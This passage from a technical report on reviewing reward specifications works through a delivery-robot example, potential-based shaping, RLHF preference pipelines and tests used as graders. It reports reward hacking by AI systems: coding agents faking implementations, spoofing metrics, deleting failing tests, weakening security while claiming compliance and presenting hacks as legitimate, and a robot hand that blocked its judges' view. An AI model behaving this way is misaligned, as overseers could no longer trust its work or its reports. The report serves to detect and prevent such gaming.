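| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happened to pass |
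| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | Changed shared data by an indirect route |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Added useless code to satisfy an automatic check |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulated timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security while reporting compliance |
| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | Presented the hack as legitimate |

The category counts add up to 6,447, with some hacks counted in more than one category. They show what models do when someone asks them to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly in 42% of these runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2%. The categories are more useful to a reviewer than the frequencies. For example, "hollow implementation" can lead a reviewer to check whether the delivery robot could register a delivery without handing anything over.

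*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) has the most finely divided list, with 54 subcategories in 10 groups. Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 recorded sessions, of which 249 contain no reward hacking. Subcategories such as "timeout manipulation" are close to a checklist for coding tasks, but most subcategories have no counterpart in a robot's reward function.

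### A matrix of types and guide words

A team that has already used guide words needs to know whether a list of failure types would add anything. To find out, it could adapt the table in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025). The table checks seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as AI systems colluding with one another. Each of the 49 cells records whether the technique is vulnerable to that condition, or that the answer is unclear.

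The purpose is to find weaknesses that protections share. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. In Dung and Mai's matrix, the three techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them would add little protection. Lists of reward failures can overlap in the same way. RH-Detect draws on both TRACE and Terminal Wrench, so a team that consults all three gets fewer independent prompts than it might think.

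Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some cells in their table don't match their text. For iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, they warn of deception and collusion in the text but mark both as no problem in the table. A team that builds such a table should write a reason beside each entry so that a colleague can catch these mistakes.

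The next table matches the failure types in this section to the guide words. The matching is new to this report and untested, and another team might fill in some cells differently.

| Known type | Closest guide words | Instance for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | PART OF, if the outcome is "without harm" | A pedestrian has to jump aside |
| Gaming the reward | NO, REVERSE, OTHER THAN | Driving back and forth |
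| Regressional | None | Keeping a policy that was lucky in its tests |
| Extremal | MORE, loosely | 300 metres of progress on a 100-metre route |
| Causal | OTHER THAN | Reaching the doorstep counts as a delivery |
| Adversarial | None | A customer delays confirmation to get a refund |
| Wrong weights | None directly | Waiting can cost 6 points and a collision only 5 |
| Wrong concept | OTHER THAN | Straight-line distance stands for progress |
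| Wrong scope | PART OF | The collision penalty covers only people |
| Means as ends | NO, REVERSE | Progress earns points without a delivery |
| Features | AS WELL AS | None, because no term scores the style of an output |
| Representations | PART OF | Arriving on time by crossing a private garden |
| Evaluator | None | None yet, because no person or AI model does the scoring |
| Environment | NO (signal), in part | Turning so that contact falls where there is no sensor |

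Guide words miss wrong weights because a weight is wrong only relative to another. They miss the regressional type because the fault lies in how the designers choose between policies. They also don't prompt designers to consider other people's aims or whether the system can influence its own score. For example, the guide word NO leads designers to check whether the software can miss a collision, but not whether the robot could learn to cause the miss.

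The evaluator row shows why a reason for "none" should be rechecked. One proposed fix was to give the delivery bonus only when the customer confirms receipt. The customer would then be part of the scoring, and a robot could score well by blocking the door until somebody pressed the confirmation button.

Conversely, EARLY and LATE have hardly any counterpart among the types. The wrong-scope type can include a restricted period, and the coding datasets include tampering with timers, but none of the types would lead a team to check the order of two signals. A team using only these lists could easily miss the doorstep collision, where the episode ends before the contact sensor has reported. The lists also lack a fault found by applying MORE, a penalty that stays the same however serious the injury.

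### Failures that nobody has recorded

A list contains only failures that somebody has already seen or imagined. Deshpande and colleagues call their taxonomy "exhaustive", but they gave it to the AI agent that generated their examples, so the fact that the examples fit is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete. RH-Detect's list grew when Quan and colleagues added Terminal Wrench and another dataset after finishing their experiments. The six headings were broad enough for both datasets, but the new material brought in subcategories, such as "specification loophole" and "verifier exploitation", that their description of the headings does not mention. Bercovich and colleagues also found that exploits were specific to each task, so even with a complete list of types, a team would still have to work out the particular exploits possible in its own task.

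Experience with known failures can also mislead. Quan and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise hacks from five datasets, then tested it on a sixth. They measured the chance that it would rate a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean example, so guessing would score 0.5. Training raised the average score across the six choices of test dataset from 0.859 to 0.895, but lowered the score on one of them from 0.869 to 0.729. Training on multiple-choice items gave a score of 0.999 on new items of the same kind, but lowered the score on free-form items from 0.783 to 0.492. Human reviewers may generalise better than a small model, but a team could reduce the same risk by completing its guide-word worksheet before anyone opens a list of known types.

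Some methods look for failures that no list contains. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning effort a model needs to get its reward, since a shortcut may take less effort than the real task. The researchers could find unknown loopholes in a dataset by grouping examples according to this measure. But the method needs a trained model, so it can extend the lists for later projects but can't check a first specification before training.

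## Calculating which behaviour the specification prefers

Guide words, control diagrams and lists of known failures help a team identify unintended behaviours that might raise the score. The team can usually determine whether a behaviour would do so by calculating its score, which takes a few minutes by hand for a small specification.

### Comparing two trajectories

Knox and colleagues describe a simple test. Take two trajectories that people rank without hesitation, add up the rewards along each, and check that the better one has the higher return. If people consider trajectory τ_A worse than τ_B, then the returns should satisfy

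$$G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

One pair that breaks this rule is enough to show that the reward function is flawed. How serious the flaw is depends on how strongly people feel about the pair.

For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. The same comparison works for the delivery robot, as do a few others based on the worksheet.

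| Trajectory | Delivery | Progress | Time | Collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt delivery | 10 | 10 | −1 | 0 | 19 |
| Standing still for 600 seconds | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Hitting someone halfway | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Hitting someone at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Shuttling back and forth without delivering | 0 | 30 | −6 | 0 | 24 |
| Shuttling, then delivering in the last second | 10 | 35 | −6 | 0 | 39 |

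Both crashes give a higher return than standing still, and both kinds of shuttling give more than prompt delivery. The robot gets the highest return by driving 350 metres forwards and 250 metres back, and handing over the parcel just before time runs out. It still delivers on every trip, so designers would have to track delivery times as well as the delivery rate to notice that a 100-second trip was taking 600 seconds.

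To test one particular behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the trajectory as little as possible. For example, adding one metre backward and one metre forward to the prompt trip raises its return from 19 to 19.08. The two trips are otherwise identical, so no other term can explain the increase.

The test requires pairs of behaviours that people rank the same way. People may well disagree about whether a parcel five minutes late is worse than a startled pedestrian, and the designers then have to decide whose ranking counts before the calculation is useful. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely a person's ranking of trajectory distributions (mixtures of outcomes with given probabilities) matches the reward function's ranking. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

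### Comparing gambles

Training compares policies by their average reward, so a team also has to check how the reward function ranks risky policies against safe ones. Knox gives the example of a car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other earns 4 per trip on average, so it ranks above staying parked, even though few people would ride in a car that crashes that often.

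The indifference point shows how much risk a reward function accepts. Let τ_A be the failed gamble, τ_B the safe option and τ_C the successful gamble. The indifference point is the success probability *p* at which gambling and playing safe score the same:

$$G(\tau_B) = p\,G(\tau_C) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_A)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{G(\tau_B) - G(\tau_A)}{G(\tau_C) - G(\tau_A)}$$

For Knox's car, *p* is 50/60, or about 0.83. Driving therefore scores better than parking if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. The designers can compare that crash rate with the risk people would accept.

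For the delivery robot, with a halfway crash as the failure and standing still as the safe option, the formula gives (−6 + 0.5)/(19 + 0.5), or −0.28. A probability can't be negative, so the result means that standing still always scores lower than taking the risk, even when a crash is certain.

### Removing the effect of the shaping reward

The progress bonus causes the shuttling and also makes the halfway crash look better. It is there only to help the robot learn, so ideally it would do that without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that such a bonus must take. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this reward for each move from *s* to *s′*:

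$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot gains points when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same number when it moves back, so a round trip earns no net bonus when rewards are undiscounted. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. They traced some well-known shaping faults to bonuses that were not based on potential.

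Over a whole undiscounted episode that ends at time *T*, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A natural potential for the robot is 0.1 times the number of metres it has moved closer to the customer. This is equivalent to the repair in the guide-word worksheet, which deducts 0.1 points for each metre moved away, so the robot can't gain points by shuttling back and forth. But the sum still contains Φ(*s_T*), the potential where the episode ends. A robot that crashes halfway keeps 5 points for progress. A robot that meets a blocked pavement halfway and waits there until time runs out scores −1, while one that drives home scores −6. Without any progress term, both would score −6, so this version of the bonus still discourages the robot from turning back.

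The potential therefore has to be the same at every ending, whether delivery, collision or timeout. If it is zero at all of them, the robot loses its accumulated progress points in the final step, and the bonus adds the same amount to every trajectory from a given start. With a discount factor below 1, the last term becomes γ^T Φ(*s_T*), which varies with the length of the episode, so zero is the only common value that works. Knox warns that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, such as the use of a tabular method, which stores a separate value for every state. Most current systems use a neural network instead.

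| Trajectory | Original reward | Deduction for moving away | Zero potential at every ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt delivery | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Standing still | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Hitting someone halfway | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Hitting someone at once | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Shuttling without delivering | 24 | −6 | −6 |
| Shuttling, then delivering late | 39 | 14 | 4 |

Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode makes prompt delivery the highest-scoring behaviour in the table. Both crashes still score higher than standing still. The time and collision penalties cause this fault, so correcting the progress bonus does not remove it.

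### How large the collision penalty would have to be

Any penalty above 6 puts both crashes below standing still, but that only settles the order. Call the penalty *C*. A prompt delivery scores 15 points more than standing still and 9.5 + *C* points more than a halfway crash. Driving and standing still therefore score the same when the chance of a collision per trip is

$$q = \frac{15}{9.5 + C}$$

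| Penalty | Collision rate at which driving and standing still score the same |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | Every trip |
| 100 | One trip in 7 |
| 10,000 | One trip in 667 |
| 1.5 million | One trip in 100,000 |

Even a collision penalty of 100, with a delivery bonus of 10, would favour driving for a robot that hit someone every eighth trip. If the designers will tolerate one collision in 100,000 trips, they need a penalty of about 1.5 million, rather than their original 5.

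The required penalty is so large partly because the robot loses points for waiting. If it could decline a trip at the start and end the episode with 0 points, driving would gain only 9 points over declining, and the required penalty would fall to about 900,000. A crash would then score below staying at the depot even with the original penalty of 5.

Knox and colleagues suggest choosing such numbers another way, by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that governments use to weigh small changes in the risk of death against cost. If one point were worth a dollar, the robot's penalty of 1.5 million would be about an eighth of the value of a statistical life.

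A very large penalty can cause problems in training. Training software that clips rewards would shrink it to 1 point. A policy that still drives badly may also learn from the penalty never to move, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves. Rare events also make the average return very noisy. At one collision per 100,000 trips, a batch of 10,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a single collision would lower the batch's average by about 150 points.

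Alternatively, the designers can leave collisions out of the reward and add a separate constraint that the collision rate must stay below one in 100,000 trips. During training, the algorithm can adjust a penalty on collisions, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it afterwards.

With a constraint, the designers set the risk they will tolerate directly, and the limit stays valid when they change something else. If they doubled the delivery bonus to 20, the penalty would have to rise to about 2.5 million to express the same tolerance, but the limit would not change. However, a policy gains nothing by being safer than the limit. With a penalty of 1.5 million, cutting the risk by one in a million is worth 1.5 points, so the robot would score better by waiting up to 150 seconds to do so. A policy can also meet a limit on average risk while being dangerous on one street, if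 many other streets are quiet.

Both approaches require evidence about rare collisions. Someone would have to observe about 300,000 trips without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. When people can state an acceptable rate for a harm, a constraint is easier to review because a reader can judge "one in 100,000" much more easily than "1.5 million points". Adding a moderate penalty would still favour policies with fewer collisions once the rate is below the limit.

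### Eight checks and a survey of driving research

Knox and colleagues included these comparisons in a list of eight "sanity checks" and applied the list to 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of them in detail. Failing one of the first four checks shows a problem with the reward function, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The table below adds a column for the delivery robot.

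| Check | Finding in the driving papers | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 used shaping rewards | The progress bonus |
| Returns that contradict people's ranking | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked | Crashes beat standing still |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's | No risk is too high |
| Loopholes that a system can learn | No blatant case, but one paper reported a car that stuck to the middle of the track | Shuttling |
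| Missing outcomes | No count | Damaged parcels, frightened people |
| Outcomes counted twice | No count | Delivery and progress both reward reaching the customer |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process | None yet |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 | No time step |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, or staying in the same lane. Each is usually good driving but sometimes dangerous, for example when a car should change lanes to get away from someone behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers, including eight of the 13 with shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward.

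Nine of the ten closely studied papers gave enough information to estimate the returns. The reward function from the original paper on CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. On an assumed route of 1 kilometre, a car that crashed halfway earned about 501 points, compared with 0 for a parked car.

Two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated their indifference points. One was for crossing intersections. It gave 0.8 for success, −1 for running out of time and −10.1 for a crash halfway, so driving scored better than waiting unless the car crashed on more than about one crossing in six. Converted to distance, that is one collision every 110 metres. The other made the collision penalty grow with the square of the car's speed and came out at one collision per 1.02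 kilometres. (The paper prints −515.71 as the return for that crash, but its indifference point follows from the correct value, which is about −2,342.)

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with crash statistics for US drivers, including a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even under the stricter reward function, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would have counted as acceptable.

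The survey makes many assumptions about route lengths and speeds, and it adds up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where crashing matters less. But the results are so extreme that reasonable changes to these assumptions would not make most of the reward functions acceptable. In the CARLA example, discounting would not change the result, because the moving car collects points from the first metre and the penalty for damage is almost zero at any discount.

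These numbers describe research code from 2017 to 2020 and are weak evidence about the cars now on the road. A 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues suggests that some of the same practices persisted. They found progress terms that rewarded speed or distance even when the car was moving away from its goal, hand-picked collision penalties whose size was hard to interpret, and nine publications whose reward functions left out comfort.

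*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found similar problems in the reward functions that come with robotics benchmarks. For HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, the researchers wrote fixed scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These scripts earned at least 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling. Because a script needs no training, the benchmark's designers could have compared trajectories in this way before releasing their rewards.

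The researchers also looked at 67 trained policies. Nine scored above 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. In a separate benchmark for assistive robots, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two of the researchers rated the behaviour. Having so few raters matters little for obvious cases, such as a robot that walks by hopping backwards, but it would matter for subtler ones, because the two agreed much less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed the task.

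### Letting a computer search for bad trajectories

A person can only compare trajectories that somebody has thought of. If the environment is small enough to model completely, a program can find the highest-scoring behaviour directly. Value iteration, a standard method, repeatedly updates its estimate of the best return obtainable from each state until the estimates settle.

The delivery robot on an empty pavement has about 60,000 combinations of position (101 metre marks) and time (601 seconds). A program working backwards from the last second would find the 39-point trip even if nobody had imagined shuttling. After repairing the progress bonus, the designers could add a blocked pavement and a pedestrian to the model, and the program would find the incentive to hit the pedestrian. It could not reveal a shortcut through a garden unless somebody had added the garden to the model too.

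For larger environments, a team can use a planner, a program that searches a simulator for sequences of actions with high returns. A planner needs no trained policy, but most planners look only a limited time ahead, so they can miss faults that appear only over longer periods. If the delivery robot's planner looked ten seconds ahead, it would find shuttling under the original reward, because going back and forth gains 0.08 points every two seconds. It would miss the incentive to hit someone on a blocked pavement, because waiting ten seconds loses only 0.1 points, while a collision loses 5.

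Some faults appear only in certain environments, so another approach is to search for environments that reveal them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that repeatedly picks a new environment for the designer to consider and updates its estimate of the reward the designer intends. In tests from six starting environments, it produced better reward functions than picking environments at random or picking ones that looked difficult. The most useful environments sometimes looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed. The researchers used a simulated designer with a known correct reward, so the tests don't show how well real designers would respond.

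In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a language model proposes a reward function, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the function after seeing the results. One system, CARD, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and checks that each new reward function ranks the successful ones above the failures before training a policy on it. A team could run the same check on hand-written trajectories before the first round.

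A language model could also help produce those trajectories. Given the specification and the statement of intent, it could write a short script for each bad behaviour it can think of, and a simulator could calculate the returns. The 2026 comparison does not test models in this role, but one of its findings is a reason to keep people in charge of the ranking. An AI judge in the study scored video clips whose camera angles hid the outcome that mattered, and the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves.

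### Repairing by trial and error

Most designers do not calculate returns. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function, repeatedly training a system, watching it and changing the reward. This risks overfitting, because the final reward function may suit one training algorithm and its settings but work badly with others.

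To measure this, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent has to eat as often as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how often the agents ate. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how much each update changes the agent) and ranked the functions again.

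The rankings were almost unrelated, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With 107 reward functions and four training algorithms, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function gave a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. The gap was smaller but still large in a rerun with more trials.

The researchers then gave 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for the same world. They used value iteration to compare each expert's reward with a simple correct one that gave a point for every step in which the agent was not hungry. For 53% of the experts, the best policy under their reward failed at the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Most of their rewards worked when the corners were adjacent.

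One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. An agent that does this collects 0.3 points per step, up to 60 over a 200-step episode, and never risks the walk to the food. Comparing the return from staying at the water with the return from also seeking food would have exposed the mistake. Of the experts, 83% chose their numbers by asking how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

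Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts they could assess (15 of 22) overfitted their reward. This figure is less convincing because experts had many chances to be counted as overfitting. The study counted an expert if any of the several rewards they had tried and rejected beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms, by a margin equivalent to four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode.

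The finding about opposite corners fits an older idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A system that meets a situation the designer didn't consider, such as a new kind of terrain, should therefore act cautiously instead of trusting the reward function's output there.

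Trial and error also makes it hard for a team to tell whether it has repaired a known fault. If the delivery robot stops shuttling after somebody changes a weight, the change may have removed the reward advantage of shuttling, or the robot may not have discovered shuttling in this training run. Calculating the returns distinguishes the two explanations. Knox and colleagues still think designers can properly watch trained systems to tune a separate shaping reward, or to correct the main reward when they learn from a trained policy's behaviour that they had misunderstood the task.

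The analysis has to be redone after every repair, so the designers can keep their ranked pairs in a file and recalculate all the returns whenever anyone edits the specification, as programmers rerun old tests after changing code. If they raise the collision penalty to 1.5 million, all the crashes in the table drop to the bottom, as intended. But a robot that hits someone once in 50,000 trips now averages about −21 by making deliveries, so it scores better by never leaving the depot.

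A change in the weights can make new behaviour worthwhile, so the old pairs do not replace another round of guide words. Under the new penalty, the robot loses no points by driving over a dog to avoid the slightest chance of touching a person. Arranging for a collision to happen where the contact sensor misses it used to avoid a penalty of 5 points and now avoids one of 1.5 million.

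## Specifications made of human preferences, rubrics and automatic graders

The delivery robot's reward is a four-line formula. Developers of language models rarely have such a formula, because nobody knows how to write one that separates good answers to open questions from bad ones. They usually ask people to compare answers, or have a program or another AI model grade them. The specification is then a procedure, and a team can still compare it with the intended behaviour, but has to examine each step.

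The standard procedure for training a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three steps. People judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A team can therefore review the specification twice before reinforcement learning begins, once after writing the procedure and again after training the reward model.

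### The nodes of a preference specification

Suppose a company is training a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. It collects questions, has the chatbot write two answers to each, and pays people to pick the better one. The nodes are the prompts, the judges, the question the judges are asked, the pairs of answers, the model of how people choose, the fitting of the reward model, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Casper and colleagues list known failures for the first four. They call a problem tractable if a better version of RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if only a different method could.

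The prompts determine where the reward model has human judgements to learn from. If nearly all the questions concern adults, its scores for advice about children's doses are guesswork. Long conversations are also likely to be scarce, because they take more time to judge.

The judges may not know enough to catch a model's mistakes. In a study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Judges can also differ from the people the system serves. OpenAI reported that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34, which would matter for a chatbot used mainly by elderly patients in other countries.

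The wording of the question can also change which answer judges choose. They may pick one answer when asked "Which answer is more helpful?" and another when asked "Which answer would a pharmacist approve?" In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the instructions to judges affect the result.

Pairwise comparisons limit what judges can express. If both answers give the same wrong dose, choosing between them cannot penalise the error. Judges also see only what is on the screen. In one case, people judging a robot hand from flat images could not tell whether it was moving towards an object or only blocking their view of it, and the hand learned to block their view.

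The next node is the assumption that turns choices into scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which *r* is the score of an answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

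The resulting gap in scores reflects how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. Suppose 95% of judges prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, but only 70% notice when a dose is dangerous. The formula gives good spelling a lead of 2.9 points and a safe dose a lead of 0.8. If these effects are additive, a well-spelt answer with the dangerous dose outscores a badly spelt answer with the safe one by about 2.1 points. The majority was right in both comparisons, so checking the original pairs would not reveal the problem.

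Fitting a reward model can go wrong even when the choices it is fitted to are good. The model can learn to give higher scores to an authoritative tone or neat formatting, which can lead to the feature hacks that Wang and colleagues list.

The last node is the drift penalty. Training maximises

$$E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and π_ref the starting model. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

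Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above all the others. The best policy gives the bad answer 13% of the time with β = 1, and 96% of the time with β = 0.5. However, a high β also preserves any mistakes that the starting model makes often.

Since 2023, many developers have switched to using an AI model as the judge, and Wang and colleagues warn that the reward then inherits that model's blind spots. For mathematics and code, developers now often use a program that checks the result. This removes the judge's opinions, but the program usually checks only the final answer, not the reasoning.

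### When the judge had fewer options than the system assumes

A choice reveals a preference only if the person could have chosen something else. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a system is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

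The general formula for choosing an option *c* from a set *C* is

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option and is unrelated to the drift penalty. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot considers two explanations equally likely. Either the shopper wants value, and the dull packet is worth 2 points more to her, or she likes packaging, and the flashy one is worth 2 points more. If she had seen both packets, she would buy the flashy one 12% of the time under the first explanation and 88% under the second. The robot assumes she did see both, so after one purchase of the flashy packet it gives an 88% probability to her liking the packaging. But she saw only the flashy packet and would have bought it under either explanation, so the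 probability should have stayed at 50%. After three such purchases, the robot's mistaken estimate rises to 99.8%.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in small grid worlds. They defined five classes of mistake and ran 24 cases of each. In four classes, the average loss of true reward was between −0.04 and 0.23, where a negative loss means the mistake happened to help. In the fifth, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. In that class, the person couldn't choose the best option, and the real and assumed sets each contained options the other lacked. The median loss was zero in every class, so a few very bad cases account for the high average. The researchers drew most of the sets at random, so the frequencies are weak evidence about real people.

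They suggest assuming that people had many options, because this makes the worst class less likely. The peanut example shows a limit of that advice. The robot's assumed set already includes everything the shopper noticed, but the inference still goes the wrong way because she noticed only one packet.

A judge comparing two answers side by side has both on the screen, but may read only the first paragraph of each. The risk of misjudging which alternatives a person had is greater when people write model answers. For example, a pharmacist who can't see a patient's records may always write "ask your doctor". If training treats this as a decision to reject a more specific answer, the chatbot may learn to be vague even when it has the records. For this node, the team should ask what else the person could have done and whether they knew they could.

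### Testing a reward model before training on it

Once the reward model exists, a team can score any text with it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used such scores to examine an open reward model trained on 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic data set meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared this model with an earlier version that had not seen the data.

The first measure, the feature imprint, estimates how many points a trait adds to the score when other traits stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 traits. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness), and the other 17, such as eloquence, were ones the reward model might have learned by accident. Training on the data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The imprint is in effect a numerical version of the guide word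 AS WELL AS, because it measures how much the reward model still rewards eloquence in addition to the intended traits.

The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the text that people rejected. It was 26%, even though the model had been trained on these pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version of the model matched people's choice and the later version did not.

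Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked as people did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked opposite to people. The two kinds of model might share a bias, or the people might have chosen carelessly. A team can tell which only by reading some of the pairs. Revel and colleagues also rewrote texts and found that a more positive tone often made the misalignment worse.

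SEAL measures traits that somebody has listed in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, search for mistakes without such a list. Their method, REFORM, uses a language model that tends to give acceptable answers. At each word or part of a word, REFORM takes the model's five most likely continuations and picks one that lowers the reward model's score, with an adjustment to keep the text readable. The result should be an acceptable answer with an unfairly low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks continuations that raise the score.

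For a request for help with stealing personal data, the two original harmful answers scored 3.4 and 2.8, while a misspelt harmful answer found by the search scored 6.0. Some of the supposed mistakes are less convincing. For a request for a shampoo prank, the search produced a refusal that scored −3.6, while a suggestion to use cat litter scored 0.7, but the refusal was full of garbled words and a sensible judge might also mark it down. The researchers had an AI model check how harmful the altered answers were, but this check does not establish that people would prefer them.

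Pathmanathan and Huang added corrected examples for 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model from scratch. Its average resistance to padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters improved, although it did slightly worse on capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. When they instead adjusted the existing reward model, accuracy on the second data set fell to about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

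Even the original reward models misordered about a third of the ordinary pairs, which a team that examines only the strange cases could overlook. The search also finds examples of failures without identifying their causes, and the researchers do not claim that it finds every failure.

### Tests as a grader

For coding tasks, the reward is often 1 if a set of tests passes and 0 otherwise. Tests can also misdescribe a task, even though they look more objective than human opinion. Suppose a shop's software crashes when a basket is empty, and the AI system is asked to make it show a total of zero. The table applies four guide words to the tests. This adaptation is also new and untested.

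| Guide word | Question about the tests | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Can they pass when the agent has fixed nothing? | The agent can delete the failing test, or recognise its input and return the expected value |
| PART OF | Do they check only part of the request? | They check that the software does not crash, but not that the total is zero |
| AS WELL AS | Do they require anything that the request leaves out? | They call a helper function by a name that the request never mentions |
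| OTHER THAN | Can something different earn the reward? | They expect an error message instead of a total of zero |

Two OpenAI audits show that such faults are common, though both concern tasks that developers use to measure coding ability, not to train models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. Experts had selected these from 1,699 candidates after three people reviewed each one. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each.

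They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function called `get_annotation` that the request never named. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the request didn't mention. For example, one request described a single bug, but its tests covered three. AS WELL AS would prompt a reviewer to look for both kinds of fault. Another 5.1% had other problems.

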